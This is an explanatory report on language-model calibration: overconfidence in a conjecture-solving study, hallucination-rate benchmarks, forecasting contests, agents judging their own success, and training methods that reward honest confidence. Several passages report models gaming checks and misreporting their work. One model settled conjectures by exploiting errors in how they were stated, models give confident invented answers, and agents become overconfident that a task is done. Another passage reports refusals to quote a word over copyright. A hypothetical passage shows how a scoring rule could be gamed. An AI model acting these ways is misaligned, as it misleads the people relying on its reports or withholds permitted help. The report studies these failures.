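In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to problems whose answers nobody knew. They asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved shapes using differential equations. Half had to be little known and half moderately well known, and the model had to estimate at least an even chance of proving or disproving each one. On 12 August it estimated its probability of success on each conjecture. It then worked on all of them until 1 September, using web search, computing tools and parallel copies of itself. A solution counted only after a separate copy had checked it. All the solutions now have proofs in Lean, though some of these proofs assume geometric facts.

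Only 87 of the 100 problems were a fair test. Eight already had solutions on 12 August. The model had solved two while drawing up the list, and other people had published solutions to the other six. Three more turned out not to be clear true-or-false questions.

The study made the last two exclusions because the model had answered the problems only by exploiting copying errors in their statements. One statement allowed a parameter to be zero, which made the equation true of every function and the conjecture trivially false. The other left out a technical condition that the original authors had intended.

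The model solved nine of the 87 problems. Its average stated probability was 0.617, so it would have solved about 54 if those probabilities had been accurate. Others solved three of the remaining 78 after the forecasts, and these count as failures for the model. The first four columns below follow Khaitan and colleagues' table, with shares converted back to numbers of problems, and the last two show the ECE calculation.

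| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Gap | Gap × share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 (4.8%) | 0.477 | 0.2303 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 (5.3%) | 0.568 | 0.1240 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 (17.6%) | 0.548 | 0.1071 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 (37.5%) | 0.450 | 0.0414 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 (0%) | 0.900 | 0.0103 |
| Total | 87 | 0.617 | 9 (10.3%) | | 0.513 |

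In the first row, for example, the gap is 0.525 − 0.048 = 0.477, and 42 of the 87 problems are in that band, so the row contributes 0.477 × 42/87 = 0.2303. The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.513, so the stated probabilities were on average about 51 percentage points too high.

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by assigning 50% confidence every time. The exclusions hardly affect the result. On the original 100 problems, with all 13 answers counted as successes, the Brier score is 0.346 and the ECE is 0.494.

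Most of the error came from the probabilities being too high overall. Subtracting 0.513 from each one would cut the Brier score to about 0.087, slightly better than the 0.093 from predicting the overall success rate of 10.3% every time. Both corrections require knowing the outcomes, but the comparison suggests that the ratings contained a little information beyond that rate.

The AUROC of 0.714 supports the same conclusion. Pairing each of the nine solved problems with each of the 78 unsolved ones gives 702 pairs, and the solved problem had the higher rating in about 71% of them, counting ties as half. A mathematician with time for only some of the problems could use the ratings to choose among them. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 0.75 or higher (23.5%), compared with five of the other 70 (7.1%). Seventeen problems picked at random would have included about two solved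 ones.

Four out of 17 is a small number, though. If the ratings had been random, at least four of the nine solved problems would still have ranked in the top 17 about 7% of the time. The line at 0.75 does not seem to have been a lucky choice, since with the line at 0.70, six of the 26 problems above it were solved, compared with three of the 61 below it.

Some of the nine solved problems were also related. One argument settled two of them and another approach settled three, so the nine successes are closer to six independent ones. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such groups, using the 92 problems that were open at the time of the forecasts, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Nearly all the evidence also comes from the obscure half of the list. The model solved only one better-known problem, which it had rated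 0.50, the lowest rating it could give.

Unequal effort could also explain some of the match between the ratings and the results. The study doesn't specify how much work went into each problem, and if the model spent longer on those it had rated highly, it would probably have solved more of them for that reason alone. It's also unclear what the model was predicting, because Khaitan and colleagues describe the forecast as success in "one or two focused sessions", while the original list referred to several weeks of work. The ratings look like a useful guide to what to try first, but the evidence for this is weaker than the AUROC alone suggests.

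### What the 50% cut-off does

The evidence of overconfidence is much stronger than the evidence of ranking ability, but the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy is hard to interpret because the model chose its own problems. A list of everything it rated at 50% or more will include problems it can probably solve and problems it overrated by accident, but not those it rated below 50% by mistake.

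Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 900 problems. It rates its chance at 10% for 300 of them, 30% for another 300 and 50% for the rest. Its average rating is 30%, so it has no overall bias. But someone who tested only the 300 problems rated at 50% would find that the model solved about 90 of them, or 30%, and would report that it was overconfident by 20 points.

Decision theorists have studied this effect. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, extended the result to any option chosen because its estimate exceeds a threshold, which is closer to what happened here.

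Psychologists had a similar argument about people. In the usual experiment, volunteers answer questions such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population, and rate their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. Volunteers tended to be overconfident, and many researchers attributed this to a bias in human thinking. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) reviewed the studies in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* and found very little support for such a bias. Results differed between questions that experimenters had selected and representative samples of questions, and difficulty did not fully explain the difference. Random error in how people used the scale could also make them appear overconfident.

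Juslin and colleagues also point out that when a scale starts at 50% and people get fewer than half the questions right, they can only look overconfident. In the conjecture study, too, no rating could be below 0.50, so a success rate of 10.3% guaranteed a gap of at least 39.7 points between confidence and accuracy. Even a model that knew in advance which nine problems it would solve could not have achieved a Brier score better than about 0.22, so the 0.25 for always saying 50% was close to the best available. This only partly excuses the model, because it put those problems on the list by claiming at least an even chance of solving each.

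Ordinary noise probably can't explain a gap of 51 points. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) covers the case of an option whose true value is one standard deviation of the estimation error below the threshold. If the option passes anyway, its estimate is too high by about 1.53 standard deviations on average. For a problem with a real chance of 40% and a typical rating error of 10 points, the overestimate would be about 15 points.

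Selection could account for the whole gap only if the ratings were close to useless for predicting which problems the model would solve. If the model had a 10% chance at every problem it considered, unbiased ratings would have to average 10%. Even if it rated every other problem at 0%, it could then give 62% to at most one problem in six. It seems more likely that the model was overconfident and that the cut-off made it look worse, though we can't tell from these data how much each contributed.

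A better test would give the model a list of problems drawn up by someone else and record every rating, including those as low as 5%. It would also test the model's ranking ability more fairly, since telling a hopeless problem from a promising one is presumably easier than telling a 55% chance of success from a 75% chance. A simpler check would have the model rate the same 87 problems again in fresh sessions, with no minimum rating. If the first ratings were high mostly by chance, the new average should be well below 0.617. If the average stayed about the same, the model would be making the same misjudgement each time.

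These results don't show how models other than ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra would do, or how it would do outside geometric analysis. Khaitan and colleagues chose it because, in their experience, it was better at mathematics than Claude Fable, and they suggest repeating the experiment with Claude Fable 5.1.

### Bins, small samples and unanswered questions

ECE depends on where the evaluator draws the bins. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a fitted model to try to avoid this. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when its stated confidence is 85%, and 85% of the time when its stated confidence is 95%, and it uses each number equally often. With one bin from 80% to 100%, the errors cancel and the ECE is zero. With separate bins for the two confidence levels, the ECE is 0.10. In the conjecture study, the model was overconfident in all five bins, so the errors don't cancel, and merging the bins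 into one would give the same ECE, apart from rounding.

Narrower bins need more questions. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns 50% confidence to its answers on ten questions, the share it gets right will miss 50% by about 12 points on average, just by chance. With 1,000 questions, the average miss is a little over one point. Because ECE ignores the direction of each miss, these chance misses don't cancel out, and a well-calibrated model can look badly calibrated on a short test. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) describes the same trade-off between fine bins and enough questions per bin. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites a proposal to let the number of bins grow with the cube root of the number of questions, so that twice as many bins would require eight times as many questions.

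The upper bands of the conjecture study contain very few problems by this standard. The 0.90 band has only one, so its success rate could only be 0% or 100%. The band below it has three successes out of eight, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 69%. That whole range is below the average stated probability of 0.825, but the true rise in success from band to band could easily be smaller or larger than the table shows.

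The evaluator also has to decide how to score questions a model doesn't answer. *ConfidenceBench*, a set of 200 private multiple-choice questions by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), includes some that almost nobody could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Dropping unanswered questions would help models that refuse the hard ones, because only their easier answers would count. *ConfidenceBench* therefore scores a refusal as a random guess among the four options with 25% confidence, which has an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

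That rule for scoring refusals also biases the results. Most refusals were on questions that asked for a particular word from a well-known book, and most of those refusals were over copyright. A model that knew the word but wouldn't quote it got the same score as one that had no idea. Five of the 15 models scored worse overall than the 0.1875 they would have got by refusing every question.

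## How well calibrated current models are

Two of the models that did better than blanket refusal on *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also did very slightly better than the one human volunteer, with Brier scores of 0.103 against 0.105. At the other extreme, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by claiming 50% confidence in every answer.

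### Two hundred private questions

The two models' lead over the human volunteer is too small to be meaningful. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score had a standard deviation of 0.012 across its three runs, six times the gap. The conditions were also unusual. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave the volunteer internet access, which helps with finding a particular word in a famous book, but allowed exactly one minute per question.

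The three also differed in how much they knew, which affects their Brier scores. Suppose a model gets a share *a* of the questions right and has no idea which ones. Its best policy is to state *a* every time, which gives a Brier score of a(1 − a). The table shows how far each score fell below that level. (The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and Brier scores.)

| | Right answers | Brier score | Score from always stating own accuracy | Reduction |
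|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | −3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −48% |

By this measure, the volunteer's confidence was the most informative, and much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's good score comes from answering more questions correctly. But one volunteer is very weak evidence about people in general.

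Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. The best models were also underconfident on questions that were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid. They mostly stated 25% confidence, which is right for a blind guess among four options, but they picked the right answer far more often than that, presumably because some options were more plausible than others. The volunteer got 28% of these questions right.

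Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%, and they had little to do with whether it was right. It came out after the two Gemini 2.5 models tested but did worse than both, so a newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated. But within a generation, the larger model consistently had the better Brier score. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then got slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121.

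### Knowing more and guessing more

None of the models in *ConfidenceBench* is close to the frontier of December 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests new models soon after release, has more recent figures, but they measure guessing rather than stated confidence. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's benchmark, which lets models decline to answer. The benchmark began with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and a revision in October 2026 removed questions that had become too easy.

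Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Correct answers don't appear in this formula, so a rate of 50% means that the model answered wrongly on half of the questions it didn't get right, not that half of all its answers were wrong. The benchmark also has a net score, which is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly.

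Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) compares two Google models. Gemini 4 Argon got 48% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 4%. This means that for every 100 questions, it gave wrong answers to about two of the 52 it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon got more right (58%) but had a higher hallucination rate (11%), or about five wrong answers among the other 42.

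The same arithmetic gives approximate results for two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%. If it got r% of the questions right, then r − (100 − r)/2 = 48, so r is about 65. Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% right and had a net score of 67, so it got about 12% wrong.

| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
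| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

(Figures are per 100 questions. Rounding makes the second row add up to 99.)

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers. It guesses on a larger share of the questions it lacks the knowledge to answer, but there are fewer of those questions. Comparing the two models by hallucination rate alone would wrongly suggest that Fable 5.2 makes more errors.

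In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2, so its accuracy was between 65% and 79%. That implies between 12 and 21 wrong answers per 100 questions.

Whether this is a fault depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A wrong answer lowers the net score by as much as a right one raises it. With a penalty five times as large, Gemini 4 Argon leads with about 38 points, followed by Carbon with 35 and Fable with 19. Someone who checks every answer would still be better off with Fable.

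A high hallucination rate also doesn't prove that a model is badly calibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is given 100 questions, and its confidence is 100% on 40 of them, 60% on another 40 and zero on the last 20. To maximize its net score, it should attempt the middle group, where it would get 24 right and 16 wrong. It would then have 64 right, 16 wrong and 20 not attempted, for a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 44%. If it declined the middle group, its hallucination rate would be zero, but its net score would be only 40.

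Low rates can mislead too. LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest, at 8%. Judging by its name, it has 1.7 billion parameters. A model that small presumably doesn't know much, and it could get a low rate by declining most questions.

The term "hallucination rate" also has no fixed meaning across the industry. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for the same model. The two must have been counting different things, so their figures can't be compared.

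### Difficult and unanswerable questions

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by experts, records how confident models say they are in their answers. When it appeared in early 2025, the best model tested got only about one question in ten right. The models were nearly always confident in their answers, so their calibration errors were above 70 percentage points.

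Calibration errors that large can shrink a lot without a model getting any better at estimating whether its answers are right. A model that always claims 90% confidence has a gap of 80 points between confidence and accuracy when it gets 10% of the questions right, and 40 points when it gets half right. Accuracy on the exam has risen since 2025, so part of any later fall in calibration error comes from models answering more questions correctly.

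*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), tests whether models correctly decline to answer questions that rest on a false premise or leave out something essential. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite its finding that training a model to reason can make it worse at declining, with an average drop of 24%, and can lead it to invent confident answers.

That does not necessarily conflict with the GPT-5 results, in which more reasoning improved the Brier score. *AbstentionBench* measured the effect of extra training, while the GPT-5 comparison varied how long one trained model reasoned. Every question in *ConfidenceBench* also has a right answer among its four options, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can detect a faulty question.

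Gemini 4 Carbon's results look more like those of *AbstentionBench*. Its hallucination rate rises from 4% at medium effort to 11% at high effort. Perhaps longer reasoning leads it to give plausible answers to questions it would otherwise not have answered. Some of those extra answers are probably right, so the extra effort may still be worth it.

### Forecasting contests

Forecasting questions have no answers yet that could leak, and people can compete on the same questions. In the FutureEval tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, bots built on language models compete against a team of ten "Pros", forecasters selected by Metaculus for their record on the site. Typical questions are how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether OpenAI will file to go public by a certain date.

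Metaculus takes the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions and combines their forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. If the event happens, the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A negative score means the Pros gave the outcome a higher probability than the bot team did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team averaged −0.26 points per question, compared with −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026.

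A score of −20 means that when the Pros gave a 50% chance to an event that then happened, the bots typically gave it about 41%. A score of −0.26 would mean the bots gave it 49.9%.

The summer result was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −6.5 to +6, so the bots could be somewhat worse or somewhat better than the Pros, but they are very unlikely to still be 20 points behind.

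People are still ahead individually. On a leaderboard that ranks each bot and each Pro, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The Pros and the bots forecast under different conditions. In the spring tournament, the Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that window, so their news was always at least as recent as the Pros'. The site also protected the bots from their worst mistakes by rejecting their wildest numeric forecasts.

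### What forecasting scores reveal about calibration

Forecasting well takes more than calibration. In the spring tournament, about a third of the yes-or-no questions resolved Yes, so a bot that answered "33%" every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which events were more likely. Head-to-head scores depend on both calibration and knowledge of the events, so near-equal scores don't show that bots and Pros are equally well calibrated.

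They do put a limit on how badly calibrated the bots can be. Suppose a team says 90% whenever the true chance is 70%. On average this costs it

100 × [0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1)] ≈ 15 points

per question compared with saying 70%. A team that bad would need much better information than the Pros to stay level with them. But if it said 80% instead, the cost would be only about 3 points, which could easily disappear in the noise. So the bot team is almost certainly free of the gross overconfidence seen on Humanity's Last Exam, while a milder case remains possible.

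This applies to the combined team, not to a language model answering alone. In the second quarter of 2025, the best of Metaculus's own simple bots, which search the web and then use a single standard prompt, came second out of 96. By spring 2026, the best of them came 18th out of 173. The leading bots that season searched several sources and combined many forecasts. More reasoning effort also helped. Metaculus ran eight pairs of its bots that differed only in this setting, and the higher-effort bot won in every pair.

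### The Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete individually on one leaderboard. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot called laertes led the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. AFP later reported that AI systems finished first and second, and that no AI had won the Cup before. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, though he works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose bot came third in the spring Cup.

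The number of entrants makes some Cup results look better than they are. One of Metaculus's own bots, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked 33rd in the spring Cup against 1,130 people, but most of the people it beat had hardly taken part. Only 54 people had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd against them.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in past forecasting tournaments. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41 in the institute's test for a difference from the superforecasters, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and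 0.16.

Some of the benchmark's questions come from regularly published data such as share prices. AI systems matched superforecasters on these in May, and they may have a natural advantage because the work is mostly looking up past figures and calculating how often something happens. The other questions come from prediction markets and often concern one-off events. Cassi's system was the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions.

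The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for the comparison in 2024. It extrapolates from them, which becomes less reliable every month, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

Market questions have another weakness. Entrants see the market's current price, so a system can match the market's calibration by copying the price, without any forecasting skill of its own. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 scored worse than that price and none has clearly beaten it. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, argues in *Not So Fast* that a system anchored to markets will overreact whenever they do. It adds that language models haven't equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits the sample is small.

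Good Judgment has an interest in that conclusion, and so do the AI companies in the opposite one. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), a founder describes an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes such accounts. They are hard to weigh without knowing how many similar systems lost money, since the founders of those systems have less reason to talk about it. FutureEval is better evidence because it includes the systems that do badly, and its Pros answer the same questions as the AI systems in the same season.

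### Predicting their own success

An agent often has to judge whether it can do a job, whether to carry on, and whether it has finished. Barkan and colleagues tested this in 2025 by asking models to estimate their chance of success before short coding tasks and at points during longer ones.

Every model was overconfident, but most gave higher probabilities to the tasks they went on to complete than to those they failed. Newer and larger models were not generally better at telling the two apart, although Claude models did improve from one generation to the next.

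On the longer tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked. This is surprising, since an agent halfway through a job has seen how it is going. On this evidence, it isn't safe to assume that an agent's final "done" is better informed than its first estimate.

Barkan and colleagues also offered models a series of tasks in which failure carried a penalty, and showed them the results of their earlier attempts. Some models, but not all, lowered their estimated chances of success after failing and made noticeably better choices about which tasks to accept. The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, so their bad decisions came mainly from inaccurate estimates.

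For example, suppose a job pays $100 if it succeeds and costs $100 if it fails. An agent that estimates a 70% chance of success expects to gain $40, so it accepts. If its real chance is 40%, it loses an average of $20 per job and will keep accepting such jobs until it revises its estimate. A general instruction to be cautious may not help much if the agent still rates the job as a good bet.

An agent needs roughly accurate probabilities to decide whether to attempt a task, or when to stop and ask for help. Uniformly inflated estimates would do no harm if it only had to choose between tasks.

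These models are now old, but newer models have the same problem. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra gave itself an average 62% chance of solving each conjecture it attempted, but solved only 10% of them. It chose the conjectures itself, which inflates the gap. The agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested also rarely recognised when a task was impossible, even though they could say so at any time.

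### How people compare

The best systems are about as well calibrated as the people they have been compared with on short factual questions and on forecasts of the news. They are still overconfident about their own long pieces of work, and when several of the strongest don't know a fact, they guess more than half the time.

Nobody gave mathematicians the task on which the models do worst, which was to pick 100 open conjectures that they had at least an even chance of settling within weeks. Mathematicians might well have overestimated themselves too, since people are known to be bad at predicting how long their own projects will take. But a mathematician who had failed at the first thirty problems would probably be less confident about the thirty-first, whereas only some of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested became less confident after failing.

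## Why stated confidence goes wrong and how training can correct it

Much of current models' overconfidence seems to come from their training. Pretraining tends to make a model's probabilities accurate, but several later stages reduce that accuracy. Researchers have restored some of it through training, though mostly on small models and short questions.

### What pretraining gives and later training takes away

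An early paper, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020), tested whether the probabilities that T5, BART and GPT-2 gave to their answers matched how often those answers were right. It reported "a relatively emphatic no".

Two years later, larger models did much better. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic's models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability the models assigned to each letter. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. But calibration became much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, because the model tended to avoid choosing it.

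They also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer before giving one. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.864. On a story-completion task, its predictions were uniformly too low and the AUROC was 0.606. Training on a wider mix of tasks fixed most of this problem, but later methods have had the same trouble with unfamiliar questions.

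Pretraining encourages calibration because its logarithmic penalty is smallest on average when the probabilities are accurate. If two tokens are equally likely to come next, a model that gives one 70% and the other 30% receives an average penalty of 0.78, while a model that gives each 50% receives 0.69.

A model can assign accurate probabilities and still make false statements. A pretrained model that knows nothing about someone's birthday may spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. It is then perfectly calibrated, but any date it writes has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result under idealised assumptions. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

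A chart in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, shows that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues had already found the same problem in a model trained on people's ratings. They largely fixed it by raising the temperature, a number that divides the model's internal scores before they become probabilities, to 2.5. With two options, this turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%. The same setting worked on three test sets, so the training seems to have exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it.

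Some kinds of later training harm calibration more than others. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained model and a version trained to imitate good answers were fairly well calibrated. The third, also trained on pairs of answers marked as better and worse, was significantly miscalibrated. Imitation uses the same penalty as pretraining, but learning from preferences doesn't reward accurate probabilities. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found preference-trained models the worst calibrated, and recovered much of the lost calibration with an extra round of fine-tuning.

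These studies mostly measured probabilities inside the model. Users of today's leading models usually see only the confidence figure the model writes, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't score.

### Why guessing pays

An exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that most AI benchmarks work this way, so developers who compete on them end up favouring models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

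Suppose a model's answer has a probability p of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, answering scores p on average and "I don't know" scores zero, so answering never does worse, even if p is 1%. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering scores

p − k(1 − p)

on average. That is more than zero only when

p > k/(1 + k)

The table gives the average score for answering. "I don't know" always scores zero.

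| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Answer if above | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2.)

Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards creates the same incentive. An attempt that ends in "I don't know" gets no reward, just like a wrong answer. If other attempts at the same problem succeed, its reward is below the average for the group, so training makes that response less likely.

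Right-or-wrong grading explains why a model answers when it is unsure, but not why it then states 95% confidence. The model would score the same if it attached a realistic 10% to every wild guess, so the grading rewards neither inflating the number nor correcting it.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later article by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026), tested what happens when the question states the penalty for a wrong answer. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were given 4,326 short factual questions. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but stating the penalty doesn't help enough if a model misjudges its chance of being right. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

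They also tried a simple remedy: the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the penalties, the remedy improved every model's score. Better scoring rules would probably help, but developers can reduce guessing without them, since Gemini 4 Argon already guesses far less than its rivals.

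### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made the stated number part of the reward. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence q. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)²

The reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer scores −0.01.

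A model might seem able to exploit this by giving answers it knows are wrong, with zero confidence, to avoid any penalty. But if an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p² − (p − q)²

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, which makes the second term zero. The remaining p² is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model should also give its best answer. Some other scoring rules don't always reward giving the best answer. With a logarithmic penalty, a model whose best answer has a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average by giving it honestly, but zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

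Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced 63.0% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, while RLCR produced 62.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.03.

The ordinary model's AUROC was 0.50 and its Brier score was 0.37, the same as if it had claimed 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was still lower than the 0.53 measured before training, apparently because its accuracy had risen from 39.7%.

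On six other sets of questions, where accuracy hardly changed, ordinary training raised the ECE from 0.40 to 0.46. RLCR lowered it to 0.21, which still leaves the model's confidence about 21 points off. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34.

When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, accuracy with RLCR was 0.2 points lower on mathematics and 1.6 points lower on other subjects than with ordinary training. Showing the model written examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR improved its calibration further, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for ordinary training. They suspect that the extra stage made the model forget things.

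### Estimating before and after reasoning

RLCR has the model state its confidence only once, after it answers. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model should also estimate its confidence before it starts, and that the two estimates need different training targets. If four of sixteen attempts at a problem succeed, the target for the first estimate is 25% on every attempt. For the second estimate, the model has a particular answer to judge, so the target is 100% for the four successes and 0% for the twelve failures.

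The team, from Cohere Labs, trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They then tested the models on new problems and on three unfamiliar sets: GPQA (difficult science), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (obscure facts). The table shows the larger model's results, based on the confidence it stated after answering.

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | ECE, GPQA | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, SimpleQA |
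|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning for accuracy or calibration | 75.1% | 0.137 | 0.248 | 0.298 | 0.887 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 83.3% | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| RLCR | 82.6% | 0.029 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| CALIBER | 81.7% | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

Ordinary training made calibration worse on all four sets, and CALIBER more than reversed this effect. Accuracy on mathematics was lower with CALIBER than with ordinary training, by 1.6 points for the larger model and 0.9 points for the smaller one. In this experiment, the larger model's accuracy on GPQA was only 42.8% with RLCR, compared with 59.9% after ordinary training and 58.0% with CALIBER.

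Finlay and colleagues chose which version of each model to report by its results on the same mathematics problems that appear in the table, so those figures slightly overstate how well every method does. The results on unfamiliar questions don't have this problem. To check whether the choice of targets mattered, they also swapped the targets. The smaller model did slightly better on mathematics after the swap, but both models had lower ECE with the original targets on all three unfamiliar sets.

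Better calibration didn't always mean better discrimination. On GPQA, CALIBER cut the smaller model's ECE from 0.419 to 0.093, but its AUROC only rose from 0.584 to 0.585. The model had learned roughly how often it gets such questions right, but was no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Its Brier score of 0.246 was slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have got by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

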